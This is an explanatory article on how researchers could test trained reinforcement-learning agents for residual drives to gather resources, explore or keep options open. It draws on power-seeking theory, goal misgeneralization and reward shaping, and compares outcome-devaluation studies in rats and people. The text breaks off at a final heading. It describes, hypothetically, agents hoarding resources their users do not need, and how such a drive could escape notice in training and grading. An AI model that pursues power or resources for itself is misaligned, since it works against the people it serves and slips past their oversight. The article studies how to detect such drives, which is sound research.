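# Testing trained agents for drives to gather resources, explore and keep options open, using new goals that make these useless or costly

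## What is a residual drive, and why can training success not reveal it?

A residual drive is an agent's tendency to gather resources, explore or keep options open even when its current goal gives it no reason to. AI safety researchers worry about such drives because an agent that accumulates money, access or computing power its users have no purpose for could come into conflict with them, and ordinary training methods might produce such an agent unintentionally. To test for a residual drive, researchers give the trained agent a new goal for which the behaviour is useless or counterproductive, and see whether the behaviour continues. A new goal is necessary even if the agent's training already contains thousands of episodes of gathering.

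### Agents, goals and a world with wood

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, usually a neural network, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. One complete run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes t steps into the episode by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that preceded high returns more likely.

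A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of its current goal as a further input, and its designers train it on many such goals. Its policy is then a function π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in situation s under goal g, and training pushes up the average return over all the training goals:

J(π) = E_g [ Σₜ γᵗ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A held-out goal is one that the designers keep out of training and use only to test the agent.

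In a simple example, an agent lives on a grid of ten by ten squares with some trees, a river and a workbench. It moves one square per step and sees only nearby squares. Stepping onto a tree puts a piece of wood in its pack, which holds three. Each episode begins with a goal, such as "build a raft", "light a fire" or "put up a fence", and each of these uses up three pieces of wood at the workbench. Finishing the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every step reduces the reward by 0.01. With no discounting, an agent that builds its raft in 30 steps gets a return of 0.70. Most possible goals in this world need wood. A few do not, such as "stand on the blue square", which can therefore serve as a held-out goal.

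The other two behaviours can also be useful in this world. The agent sees little of it at a time, so exploring helps it find the trees. If there is also a gate that locks behind whoever passes through it, the agent can keep its options open by staying on the near side until it has what it needs.

### Why the same means serve so many goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain means are useful for nearly any end. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates and lists resources, information and open options among the proposed means. In the wood world, wood is useful for rafts, fires and fences, so an agent that does not yet know its goal benefits from holding some. Knowing the map helps with whatever goal comes next. An agent on the near side of the gate can still reach the far side,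 but it cannot return once it has crossed.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the point about options into mathematics. They measure the power of a state s by how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V*_R is the best return available from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps power bounded as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and with n such places the power is n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues proved that when one action leads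 to a region containing a relabelled copy of everything another action leads to, most reward functions favour the larger region. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of shuffling any reward function's values across states, at least as many favour the larger region as favour the smaller. The theorem covers optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to later work.

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence applies as widely as its advocates suppose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization holds that having certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents usually have several concerns at once. For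 example, money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank to get it.

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) argues that even an agent with a single goal and no scruples may have reason not to pursue useful resources, because pursuing them can interfere with the goal. If its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources delays the delivery. Gallow also works out what decision theory would recommend to an agent whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but not towards gathering resources. Between any two particular acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

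That last result is weaker than it sounds. Ten plans in the wood world might be equally likely to be best, but if nine of them start at the trees, fetching wood is still the likely first move. However, counting plans or states has its own problem, which Thorstad illustrates by changing Turner's model. He replaces the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but not leave. By the theorem, most reward functions now favour going there. Either agents really would let their designers put them in Dreamland, which makes the danger easy to remove, or a sensible agent would treat all those near-identical states as one, which makes the number of states a poor guide to behaviour.

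Tarsney takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options when nothing is known about the agent's goals, which limits the claim's value for prediction. He expects the claim to predict better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Most of this matters less than it seems to for a test on trained agents, because the experimenter decides how often wood helps. It matters more for what we could learn from the test about agents outside the grid. The less often gathering helps in real tasks, the fewer opportunities there are for training to strengthen it.

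### Two explanations, one behaviour

Suppose that the agent has finished training and fetches three pieces of wood in every episode. According to the competence explanation, it gathers only because, and only when, it has learned that gathering serves the current goal. The rival hypothesis is a residual drive, in which case the agent would go on fetching wood under a goal that has no use for it. The difference is easy to write down as two quantities that an agent might act to maximise:

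- competence: R_g
- residual drive: R_g + λW

Here R_g is the return on the current goal, W is the number of pieces of wood gathered, and λ is the drive strength, the return the agent would give up to gather one piece of wood it has no use for.

With λ at 0.05, the competent agent visits three trees, walks to the workbench and finishes the raft in 30 steps, for a return of 0.70. The agent with the drive does the same, because its pack has no room for a fourth piece and each extra step subtracts 0.01. The drive raises its internal total to 0.85, but the training algorithm receives 0.70 from both agents. Every plan that finishes the goal gets the same extra 0.15, so the drive does not change how those plans rank. The same holds in any world where the best plan for each training goal already includes as much gathering as the world allows. In such worlds, a higher training return is not evidence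 for either hypothesis.

The two agents behave slightly differently if the set-up is loosened so that the pack holds five pieces. The agent with the drive will then pick up a fourth whenever the detour is shorter than five steps, which loses it at most 0.04. In an agent that still plays imperfectly, that looks like ordinary error. Similarly, a real system might tend to reserve slightly more computing time than its experiments need, and each decision could pass for an innocent misjudgement.

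Closer supervision does not solve this problem either. Some training schemes grade how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds, but during training an agent with the drive walks to the same trees as one that calculates competently, so a grader who approves of the walk may be strengthening either the drive or the calculation. A developer also cannot assume that a training method will never produce a drive because one agent trained with it showed none. Training runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point, can produce agents that behave differently, so one run could produce a competent agent and the next an agent with a drive, even if their training returns match.

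*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways in which a policy that behaved well in training can fail in a new situation. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently, as an agent would if it kept walking into the river. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a goal other than the intended one, as an agent would if it took the shortest route past three trees before heading to the blue square.

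### How a means could become an end

One argument that training breeds such drives has been the subject of debate among alignment researchers. It speaks of power, of which wood is a modest case, and it has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to accomplish tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. The process of setting them up will strengthen whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and that behaviour will generalise.
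3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The system will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking over and over.
6. The circuits that training has strengthened in this way will probably give priority to gaining power as such, and not merely to gaining it for the user's benefit.

The argument concludes that the system will probably seek power for itself when it can. In the wood world, the designers make the first five premises true by construction. Outside it, the doubts of Gallow and Thorstad apply to the third premise, since a task that would merely go better with more resources need not involve acquiring any. The argument depends mostly on the sixth premise. Reinforcement strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded actions. One network might contain a circuit that amounts to "go to the trees if the goal needs wood", and another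 a circuit that amounts to "go to the trees". Both would have led to the same rewarded episodes. So what the premise describes can happen, and how often it does depends on which circuit is easier for the network to learn.

Defenders of the argument point to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to echo their users' opinions. Human raters reward agreeable answers across many tasks, and models trained on those ratings become agreeable in general. The parallel is suggestive, but agreeable answers usually still earn approval, so sycophancy doesn't settle the disputed step, which is whether an agent with a residual drive would keep gathering resources where gathering earns nothing.

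Ngo and colleagues reach a similar prediction from the more general rule that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this with human evolution, which left people with a desire for social approval because approval correlated with reproductive success. They also argue that it is no coincidence that resources are a convergent means, since whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will tend to be useful afterwards for roughly the same reasons. Such goals may also be favored because they are simpler. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network may represent a goal more simply when it has fewer restrictions, and "gather wood" has fewer than "gather wood when this goal calls for it".

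Ngo and colleagues' position paper offers a mechanism and an analogy on this point, but no experiment. They expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many, but not all, accidental correlations of this sort. They also acknowledge that a policy might learn the unwanted goal along with narrow exceptions for cases where pursuing it is not rewarded.

### Why it might stay a means

However, goal-conditioned agents receive their goal as an input. In the wood world, a tree square yields no reward and each step towards it carries a penalty of 0.01, so wood is useful only for making rafts and fences. A network that has learned what rafts and fences require could work out, when given the goal "stand on the blue square", that it needs no wood, and go straight there.

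An agent that is told its goal may still not use that information, however. If every training goal needs the same three pieces, the best opening moves are the same under every goal, and the network can ignore the goal description until it has collected them. How much a more varied set of goals corrects this is an empirical question. Thorstad expects broader training to help a good deal. He grants that a simple agent trained on one game may come to value an item for its own sake when it was useful only as a means, but he thinks this much less likely for a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge.

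Other critics doubt that there is a real difference between a residual drive and sensible planning. An agent that serves many people in changeable circumstances does well to keep some savings, buy insurance and add checks to its code, even when it cannot say what they will be for, so gathering with no visible purpose may just be a competent response to uncertainty. These critics add that no agent deliberates about every step. A muscle contracts on a signal without weighing reasons, and a circuit that simply makes an agent fetch wood may be how a sensible agent carries out a sensible policy.

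The claim that an agent has a residual drive is about the whole agent, and whether it gathers resources when no wider plan of its own calls for them. This shows in its behaviour only if the situation gives it no prudent reason to gather. Suppose the blue square is ten steps away, in plain view, and the episode ends on arrival. A competent agent without the drive walks there and earns 0.90, while an agent with a strong enough drive collects three pieces of wood first and arrives later.

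## How can a new goal separate a drive from competence?

To test whether a trained agent has a residual drive, an experimenter can freeze its weights, choose a goal and layout in which wood is useless and fetching it hurts performance, and count how often the agent fetches wood anyway. Each such test is called a probe.

### What each step rules out

Freezing the network keeps the agent's skills fixed, because it can't learn during the test. The experimenter also keeps the world as it was in training, with the same trees, moves and pack. Before the probe, the experimenter checks that the agent still fetches wood when the goal is a raft, and that it can find the blue square in a layout with no trees. Without these checks, an agent that gathers nothing may be unable to find the trees, and an agent that visits one may be lost. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) explains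 that where we already know an agent has a capability, we can observe how willing it is to use it. It also gives an example in which the agent cannot reach the cheese whatever it does. A random walk is then as good an attempt as any other, so a purely behavioural measure cannot distinguish wandering from pursuing the cheese. The agent in a probe must therefore be able both to reach the wood and to leave it alone.

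Next, the experimenter removes the benefit of gathering, which requires a goal held out from training. If "stand on the blue square" had been a training goal, every needless visit to a tree would have lowered the return, and the agent might have learned an exception for blue squares and nothing more general. Ngo and colleagues allow for narrow exceptions of this kind. The layout must also remove the benefit, so the blue square is in plain view and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. The agent might still wrongly believe that it could need wood, and the experimenter has to rule that out separately.

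Finally, the experimenter makes gathering reduce the agent's return on its current goal, and repeats the probe with reductions of several sizes. Under the competence explanation, the agent will walk straight to its goal whenever gathering lowers its return. If it has a residual drive of strength λ, it will gather while the reduction is smaller than λ and stop once the reduction is larger.

### Detours as prices

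Some alignment researchers have suggested measuring what a trained agent values by the detours it makes. They planned to offer the agent several things that had accompanied reward in training, placed so that fetching one would take it off the direct route to another. On this view, an agent that makes a detour for an object must value it to some extent, and moving the object nearer or further away shows how much.

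Suppose each step now reduces the return by 0.02, twice as much as before, and reaching the blue square, 10 steps away, gives a reward of 1. Walking straight there returns 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.80. Passing through a tree slightly off the route to collect wood makes the walk 14 steps long, which lowers the return by 0.08, to 0.72. An agent that maximises R_g + λW takes this detour if λ is above 0.08, because 0.72 + λ is then greater than 0.80.

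The experimenter can then move the tree to vary the length of the detour. On a grid where the agent moves one square at a time in four directions, a detour always adds an even number of steps, so the shortest detours are 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps, which cost 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. An agent that accepts a detour of 4 steps and refuses one of 6 has a λ between 0.08 and 0.12. Two trees side by side would narrow the range. A detour of 10 steps that brings two pieces of wood costs 0.10 per piece, so an agent that refuses it has a λ below 0.10, provided that it values the second piece as much as the first.

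If the agent chooses consistently, the experimenter can settle the range in at most three probes by starting with a detour of 6 steps and then trying a shorter or longer one depending on what the agent chooses. Amin and Singh (2016) proved a much more general result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. In a single fixed environment, many different rewards fit the same behaviour, as in the training episodes of the wood world. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can freely change how actions lead from state to state can recover an optimal agent's reward as fully as theory allows, in a small number of experiments.

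An agent's behavior cannot determine the units of its reward, even in theory, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to every state does not change what the agent does. λ is therefore an exchange rate between wood and return on the current goal, not a quantity that an experimenter could read off inside the network. A value of 0.10 means that the agent would give up a tenth of the blue square's reward for one piece of wood.

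The experimenter also has to calculate the loss from a detour with the same discount the training algorithm used. With γ at 0.99, the reward for the blue square shrinks while the agent is away at the tree, so the 4-step detour lowers the return by about 0.11. Ignoring the discount would give a loss of 0.08 and an estimate of λ that is too low.

### Agents that choose noisily

Trained agents are rarely so consistent. Many reinforcement learning policies choose actions with some randomness, and even a good one sometimes makes a poor move, so the claim that an agent never makes a detour for something it doesn't value is too strong. A common way to allow for this is to let the chance of gathering rise smoothly with the advantage of doing so:

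P(gather) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λ + u − c)/τ))

Here u is how much the wood helps with the current goal, c is the price and τ is the noise. When τ is close to zero, the agent always takes the better option. When τ is large, it chooses almost at random.

The formula also explains why training goals are uninformative. Suppose wood raises the return on a raft by 0.5, with c at 0.08 and τ at 0.05. An agent with no drive would skip the wood about once in 4,400 episodes, and an agent with a λ of 0.10 about once in 33,000. Both agents would appear to gather wood every time. Because λ and u appear only as a sum, an experimenter can attribute gathering to λ only if u is known, and the simplest way to know u is to make it zero.

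With u at zero and τ at 0.05, the two agents come apart:

| Extra steps | Price | Return | Chance of gathering, λ = 0 | Chance of gathering, λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 31% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 17% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 8% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 4% | 23% |

One visit to the tree is weak evidence of a drive, since an agent without the drive takes the 4-step detour in about one episode out of six. Repeating the test gives much stronger evidence. Over ten episodes with the same detour, an agent with the drive will gather about six times on average. An agent without it would gather six or more times in only about one out of 400 such sets of ten episodes.

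Testing a single detour length is not enough, however, because a careless agent can look like one with a weak drive. An agent with a λ of 0.06 and a τ of 0.05 takes the 4-step detour 40% of the time, and so does an agent with no drive and a τ of 0.20. At 8 steps their rates are 12% and 31%. The experimenter can therefore test several detour lengths and fit a curve to the gathering rate as a function of the reward lost. The loss at which the agent gathers half the time is λ, and the steepness of the curve around that point gives τ. Under this formula, an agent with no drive never gathers more than half the time when the detour loses reward, however high its τ is.

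Noise is helpful in one respect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that when choices follow this same formula, noisy choices show how much more valuable one option is than another, while perfectly consistent choices show only which is better. If an agent with no noise accepts the 4-step detour, the experimenter learns only that its λ is above 0.08. If a noisy agent accepts it 60% of the time and the experimenter knows that τ is 0.05, its λ must be 0.10. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other forms. Real agents' mistakes may well not fit the formula. For example, an agent that has passed the trees in every training episode may drift towards them when it errs, which would inflate the estimate of λ.

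Varying the number of steps it takes to gather wood also tests whether the model fits the agent. If an agent gathers equally often when wood takes 2 steps and when it takes 8, no value of λ describes it well, and it is more likely to be following a fixed routine than weighing wood against return.

### Why free wood is weak evidence

A useless probe offers the agent something that neither helps nor hinders its new goal. For example, the experimenter could lay out two routes to the blue square, each 10 steps long, with a tree on one of them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built such a probe by putting a key with nothing to unlock on one of two equally short paths. These probes are easy to set up, but an agent loses nothing by choosing the route with the tree, so an agent with no drive to gather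 resources could also choose it.

The table's figure of 50% for an agent with no drive makes the useless probe look better than it is. It assumes that an indifferent agent chooses at random, but an indifferent agent can behave in any way. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent whose reward is the same everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, so it may behave exactly as if it preferred something, and no number of experiments can rule out that it is indifferent. The agent in the wood world wants the blue square but is indifferent between the two routes. It might always go up before it goes left, and if the tree is on the upper route, it will then gather in every episode.

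An experimenter can control for that habit by moving the tree to the other route in half of the episodes. A habit of stepping on trees is harder to control for. Training has rewarded the agent for thousands of walks past trees, and when two routes are equally good, nothing discourages it from taking the familiar one. Gathering that persists in a probe where wood is useless would then be a residual drive in the literal sense, since the behaviour continues after the reason for it is gone, but the agent might stop if gathering took a single extra step. A user has much less to fear from such an agent than from one that gives up a tenth of its reward for each piece of wood.

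In a costly probe, the route to the tree is worse than the other, so there is no tie for a habit to break. An agent with no drive has a reason to avoid the tree, and one that goes there regularly is accepting a worse route to get something. Even if we assume that ties are broken at random, a single visit to the tree is 1.8 times as likely from the agent with a λ of 0.10 as from the agent with none when the wood is free, and 3.6 times as likely when it costs 0.08. At a cost of 0.16 the ratio is about 6, although such visits are rare. Of the five detours in the table, the 4-step one provides the most evidence per episode about whether an agent has a drive with a λ of 0.10, counting both visits and refusals.

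Useless probes can help find weak drives that costly probes miss. When an agent refuses a detour in a costly probe, we learn only that its λ is smaller than the return it would lose by taking the detour. An agent with a λ of 0.02 would refuse every detour on the grid and pass, but it would tend to take free wood. An agent that leaves free wood alone about as often as it takes it, wherever the tree stands, probably has no drive worth measuring. So an experimenter could use useless probes to find agents that deserve a closer look and costly probes to decide which of them have a drive. The same reasoning applies to exploring, where the agent loses steps by looking at squares it doesn't need to see, and to keeping options open, where it loses return by staying on the near side of the gate.

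### A bonus that no probe can detect

All of these tests rely on the agent giving something up. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonus rewards leave an agent's best behaviour unchanged. Their answer in effect identifies the attachments an agent can have without ever giving anything up for them. Designers often add bonus rewards in training to guide an agent towards its goal, a practice called reward shaping, but this can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, recalls an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

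The answer is a bonus that the agent has to pay back. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On every move the agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses that of the state it leaves. Going round in a circle earns it nothing, because it returns to the potential it started with. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses over an episode of N moves. All the terms in the middle cancel, and if U is the ordinary return, the return with the bonuses is

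U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), the potential of the state it starts in. If the potential of the final state is zero, every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

In the wood world, let Φ be 0.10 for each piece of wood in the pack, with no discounting. The agent gains 0.10 when it steps onto the tree and loses 0.10 when the episode ends, because the pack no longer counts. The 14-step walk is worth 0.72 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.72 and the straight walk is worth 0.80, so the agent goes straight to the blue square, as an agent with no interest in wood would. If the agent keeps the bonus, as the agent with a λ of 0.10 does, the longer walk is worth 0.82 and it goes to the tree. A 4-step detour can reveal that agent's drive for wood, but no detour can reveal the same bonus in an agent that loses it when the episode ends.

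The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Unless the agent discounts the future very steeply, the bonus makes it prefer the state with no reward.

Noisier choices do not reveal a bonus that is later taken back either. Skalse and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's noisy policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping, among other changes. The bonus shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the noise depends only on the differences between those values. Real agents' imperfections do not reveal the bonus, because it leaves the ranking of all plans unchanged, not only the best one.

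The blind spot is narrow. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the other half of the theorem, that potential shaping is the only additive change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies whatever the rules of the environment. Any other bonus changes the best behaviour in some environment, though the experimenter has to find one. Amin and Singh's result that a well-chosen set of environments reveals the reward is consistent with this, because they consider only rewards that depend on the state the agent arrives in. A potential-shaping bonus also depends on the state the agent leaves.

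It is also debatable whether the blind spot matters. An agent that optimises perfectly and has to give back its bonus will never sacrifice any of its users' return for wood, so its λ is zero by definition. What goes on inside the agent may be of philosophical interest, but it makes no difference to what the agent does with the wood.

The theorem matters more for interpreting a positive result. Designers often give agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, to encourage exploration during training. If the agent keeps that bonus, it has been rewarded for exploring as such, so later exploration without a reason does not show that a means has turned into an end. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers a way to convert such bonuses into the repaid form, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement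 Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas in current systems novelty wears off and value estimates change during training. An experimenter who wants to study residual drives would do better to train without such bonuses, or at least to know exactly what the agent was rewarded for.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent has learned, or can foresee, that it will lose the bonus later. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a bonus that is later taken back has the same effect on a common type of learner as starting it with higher estimates of the value of certain states. In the wood world, this would amount to initial optimism about carrying wood, which further training corrects. If training stops early, some of that optimism may remain and the agent may still make detours. An agent that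 plans only five steps ahead would also count the 0.10 it gains at the tree but not the 0.10 it loses at the end, if the end is more than five steps away. A probe with the tree near the start and the blue square far beyond it would reveal such an agent, but one with the tree right beside the blue square probably would not.

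## What have tests of this kind shown in animals and people?

Psychologists have run a similar test on animals since the early 1980s. In an outcome devaluation test, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unattractive and then watches whether the rat still presses. If the rat stops, it was pressing to get the food. If it carries on, it no longer has its original reason to press, like an agent that still gathers wood on the way to the blue square. Long training can make rats carry on pressing, but psychologists have had great difficulty reproducing this effect in people. Other experiments, however, have found people earning more than they could use and paying to keep options that were not worth having.

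### Pressing for spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson reported the effect of devaluation on lever pressing in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then gave some rats the pellets together with an injection that made them ill, and gave other rats the pellets and the illness at separate times. The rats that received the two together came to eat fewer pellets. When returned to the lever, they also pressed it less than the other rats, although it no longer produced pellets for either group.

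A general loss of appetite could explain that result, so the design included a control. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) reports that the rats also received a different food whether or not they pressed the lever. They pressed less when the experimenters had spoiled the food that the lever produced than when they had spoiled the free food, so they must have remembered which food the lever produced.

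Adams then varied the amount of training in a study published in 1982. One group of rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and another made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group pressed just as much whether or not the food had been devalued.

More training does not always have this effect. Klossek and colleagues cite experiments in which rats that chose between two actions producing different foods still responded to devaluation after long training. In their own experiment, 42 children aged three and four touched butterflies on a screen to start clips from two cartoons. Half of the children saw both butterflies on every trial and the other half saw one at a time, but both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then repeated the clips from one cartoon until it was likely to bore the children, and left them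 with both butterflies for a minute without any clips. Children who had trained with a choice favoured the butterfly for the other cartoon, while the rest showed no such preference. So whether a behaviour persists after its outcome loses value depends partly on whether training gave the learner a reason to compare alternatives.

### Habit and desire

Psychologists attribute the overtrained rats' persistence to habit. An action is goal-directed if the animal knows what the action produces and decides whether to do it based on how much it currently wants that outcome. In a habit, the situation triggers the action directly, regardless of the outcome, so a rat can press out of habit without wanting the pellets.

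*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* found that rats can keep pressing a lever out of habit when they no longer want the food reward. After researchers made rats averse to the food, the rats visited the food tray less than rats that still liked it, but the aversion did not affect their lever pressing.

Results from the wood world are harder to interpret. Illness removes a rat's desire for the pellet itself, so any pressing that remains is probably habit, but a new goal can make wood useless without removing a desire for it. If the agent still fetches wood, it may be repeating a routine, as trained networks can, or it may have come to value wood for its own sake. Psychologists sometimes devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill, and an experimenter could do something similar by starting the probe with the agent's pack already full. An agent that wants wood would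 then have all it can carry and walk straight to the blue square, while an agent with a habit of visiting trees might still go to them.

### Why the test gives no rewards

Experimenters normally run outcome devaluation tests in extinction, meaning that the response no longer produces anything. If pellets kept coming, the rat would learn during the test that pressing now produces something unpleasant, and the experimenter would be measuring that new learning. *Stimulus control of habits*, another study of rats, used both unrewarded and rewarded tests. Rats that had learned to avoid the sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats in the unrewarded test but less once the pellets returned, so the rewarded test alone would have hidden the habit.

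Even with frozen weights, an agent with memory can adapt within an episode if its inputs include its rewards, so the experimenter should also remove rewards from those inputs.

Experimenters also check separately that the devaluation worked, usually by offering the food and measuring how much the animal eats. But in some experiments, a rat that fell ill once after drinking sugar water kept pressing a lever for it unless it had tasted the sugar again before the test. Without that second taste, the rat had not yet discovered that it disliked the sugar, so it was acting sensibly on old information. Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues later tried to reconcile the findings by training rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Illness reduced the second action, which came just before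 the sugar, even in rats that had not tasted the sugar again, but it reduced the first action only in rats that had.

The equivalent mistake with an agent is to conclude that it has a drive to gather wood when it has not understood that its new goal makes wood useless.

### Five attempts to create habits in people

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown overtraining producing habits in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, for one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five attempts to produce the same effect, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

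In one of the five attempts, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told participants that it would receive no more shocks, and kept showing the warning signals. People pressed 74% less often on the disconnected side and only 2% less often on the other. Extra training did not significantly change this gap. The table shows all five attempts. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the results are if extra training doesn't change how people respond to devaluation than if it does.

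| Task | People | Amount of training compared | Bayes factor against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Earning coins under time pressure | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

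The experiments with shocks and noise are inconclusive, since a Bayes factor near 1 supports neither an effect of extra training nor its absence. The other three provide moderate evidence that extra training had no effect, at least in the amounts tested. The checks also showed that devaluation worked. For example, in both snack experiments, people wanted the snack less after eating it, by the same amount whether they had trained for one day or three.

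People made some responses for devalued outcomes in all five experiments, particularly for the snacks, but those responses did not increase with training. In the snack tests people could press as often as they liked, so they had little reason not to press for an unwanted snack. The Amsterdam experimenters added a test in which they told people to respond only for the snack they preferred. On average, people pressed for the other snack on fewer than three of 27 opportunities. As in the wood world, behaviour that persists when it carries no penalty may disappear once there is a reason to stop.

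de Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy adults may form habits but override them easily when they are paying attention. Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made that harder. The training may also have been too short, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit.

Later results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training produced habits when people trained with a game on their phones. However, people who engaged more with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had received more training and more rewards. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to a costly probe, in which responding prevents a reward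 that would otherwise come. It did not detect habits. Repetition alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a behaviour will outlast its purpose, and training an agent for longer will not necessarily give it a drive.

### More chocolate than anyone would eat

*Overearning* (2013), by Christopher Hsee and his colleagues, is a more direct study of gathering. Outside the laboratory it is hard to say that someone earns too much, because the money might be for retirement, emergencies or heirs. Hsee therefore removed those reasons, according to Chicago Booth's *Why You’re Working Too Hard*, and argued that people who still earned more than they needed were really overearning.

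Participants first earned chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise and then had time to eat them. According to Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises research, they had to leave behind any chocolate they did not eat, and the experimenters told them that their only aim was to be as happy as possible. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that people who earned a chocolate for every 20 noises earned about 11 and ate about 4, so they listened to roughly 140 noises for chocolate they did not eat.

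Participants might have earned extra because they could not predict their appetite. The researchers described the procedure to other people and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The most favourable number was also 4, so the right amount was not hard to predict. A few spare chocolates would still be reasonable insurance, but seven spares is a lot for someone who expects to eat four.

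Hsee and colleagues attribute the surplus to "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until tired instead of until one has enough. This is not quite a habit, nor is it a desire for chocolate. People who stop when tired will earn fewer chocolates when each one takes more noises, and an experimenter who looked only at that drop could wrongly conclude that they were weighing chocolate against noise. An equivalent agent would gather for a fixed number of steps regardless of what the wood was worth.

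The consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, in *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, objects that the study was too narrow to support general claims about overearners. This is a fair criticism of claims about people's careers, but a weaker one of the experiment's design, which was narrow on purpose. The more serious limit for our question is that the participants had spent their lives in a world where savings are useful, and nobody can rerun a person's upbringing with different rewards. So the experiment shows that people gathered more than they could use, but not what kind of training causes this.

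### Paying to keep doors open

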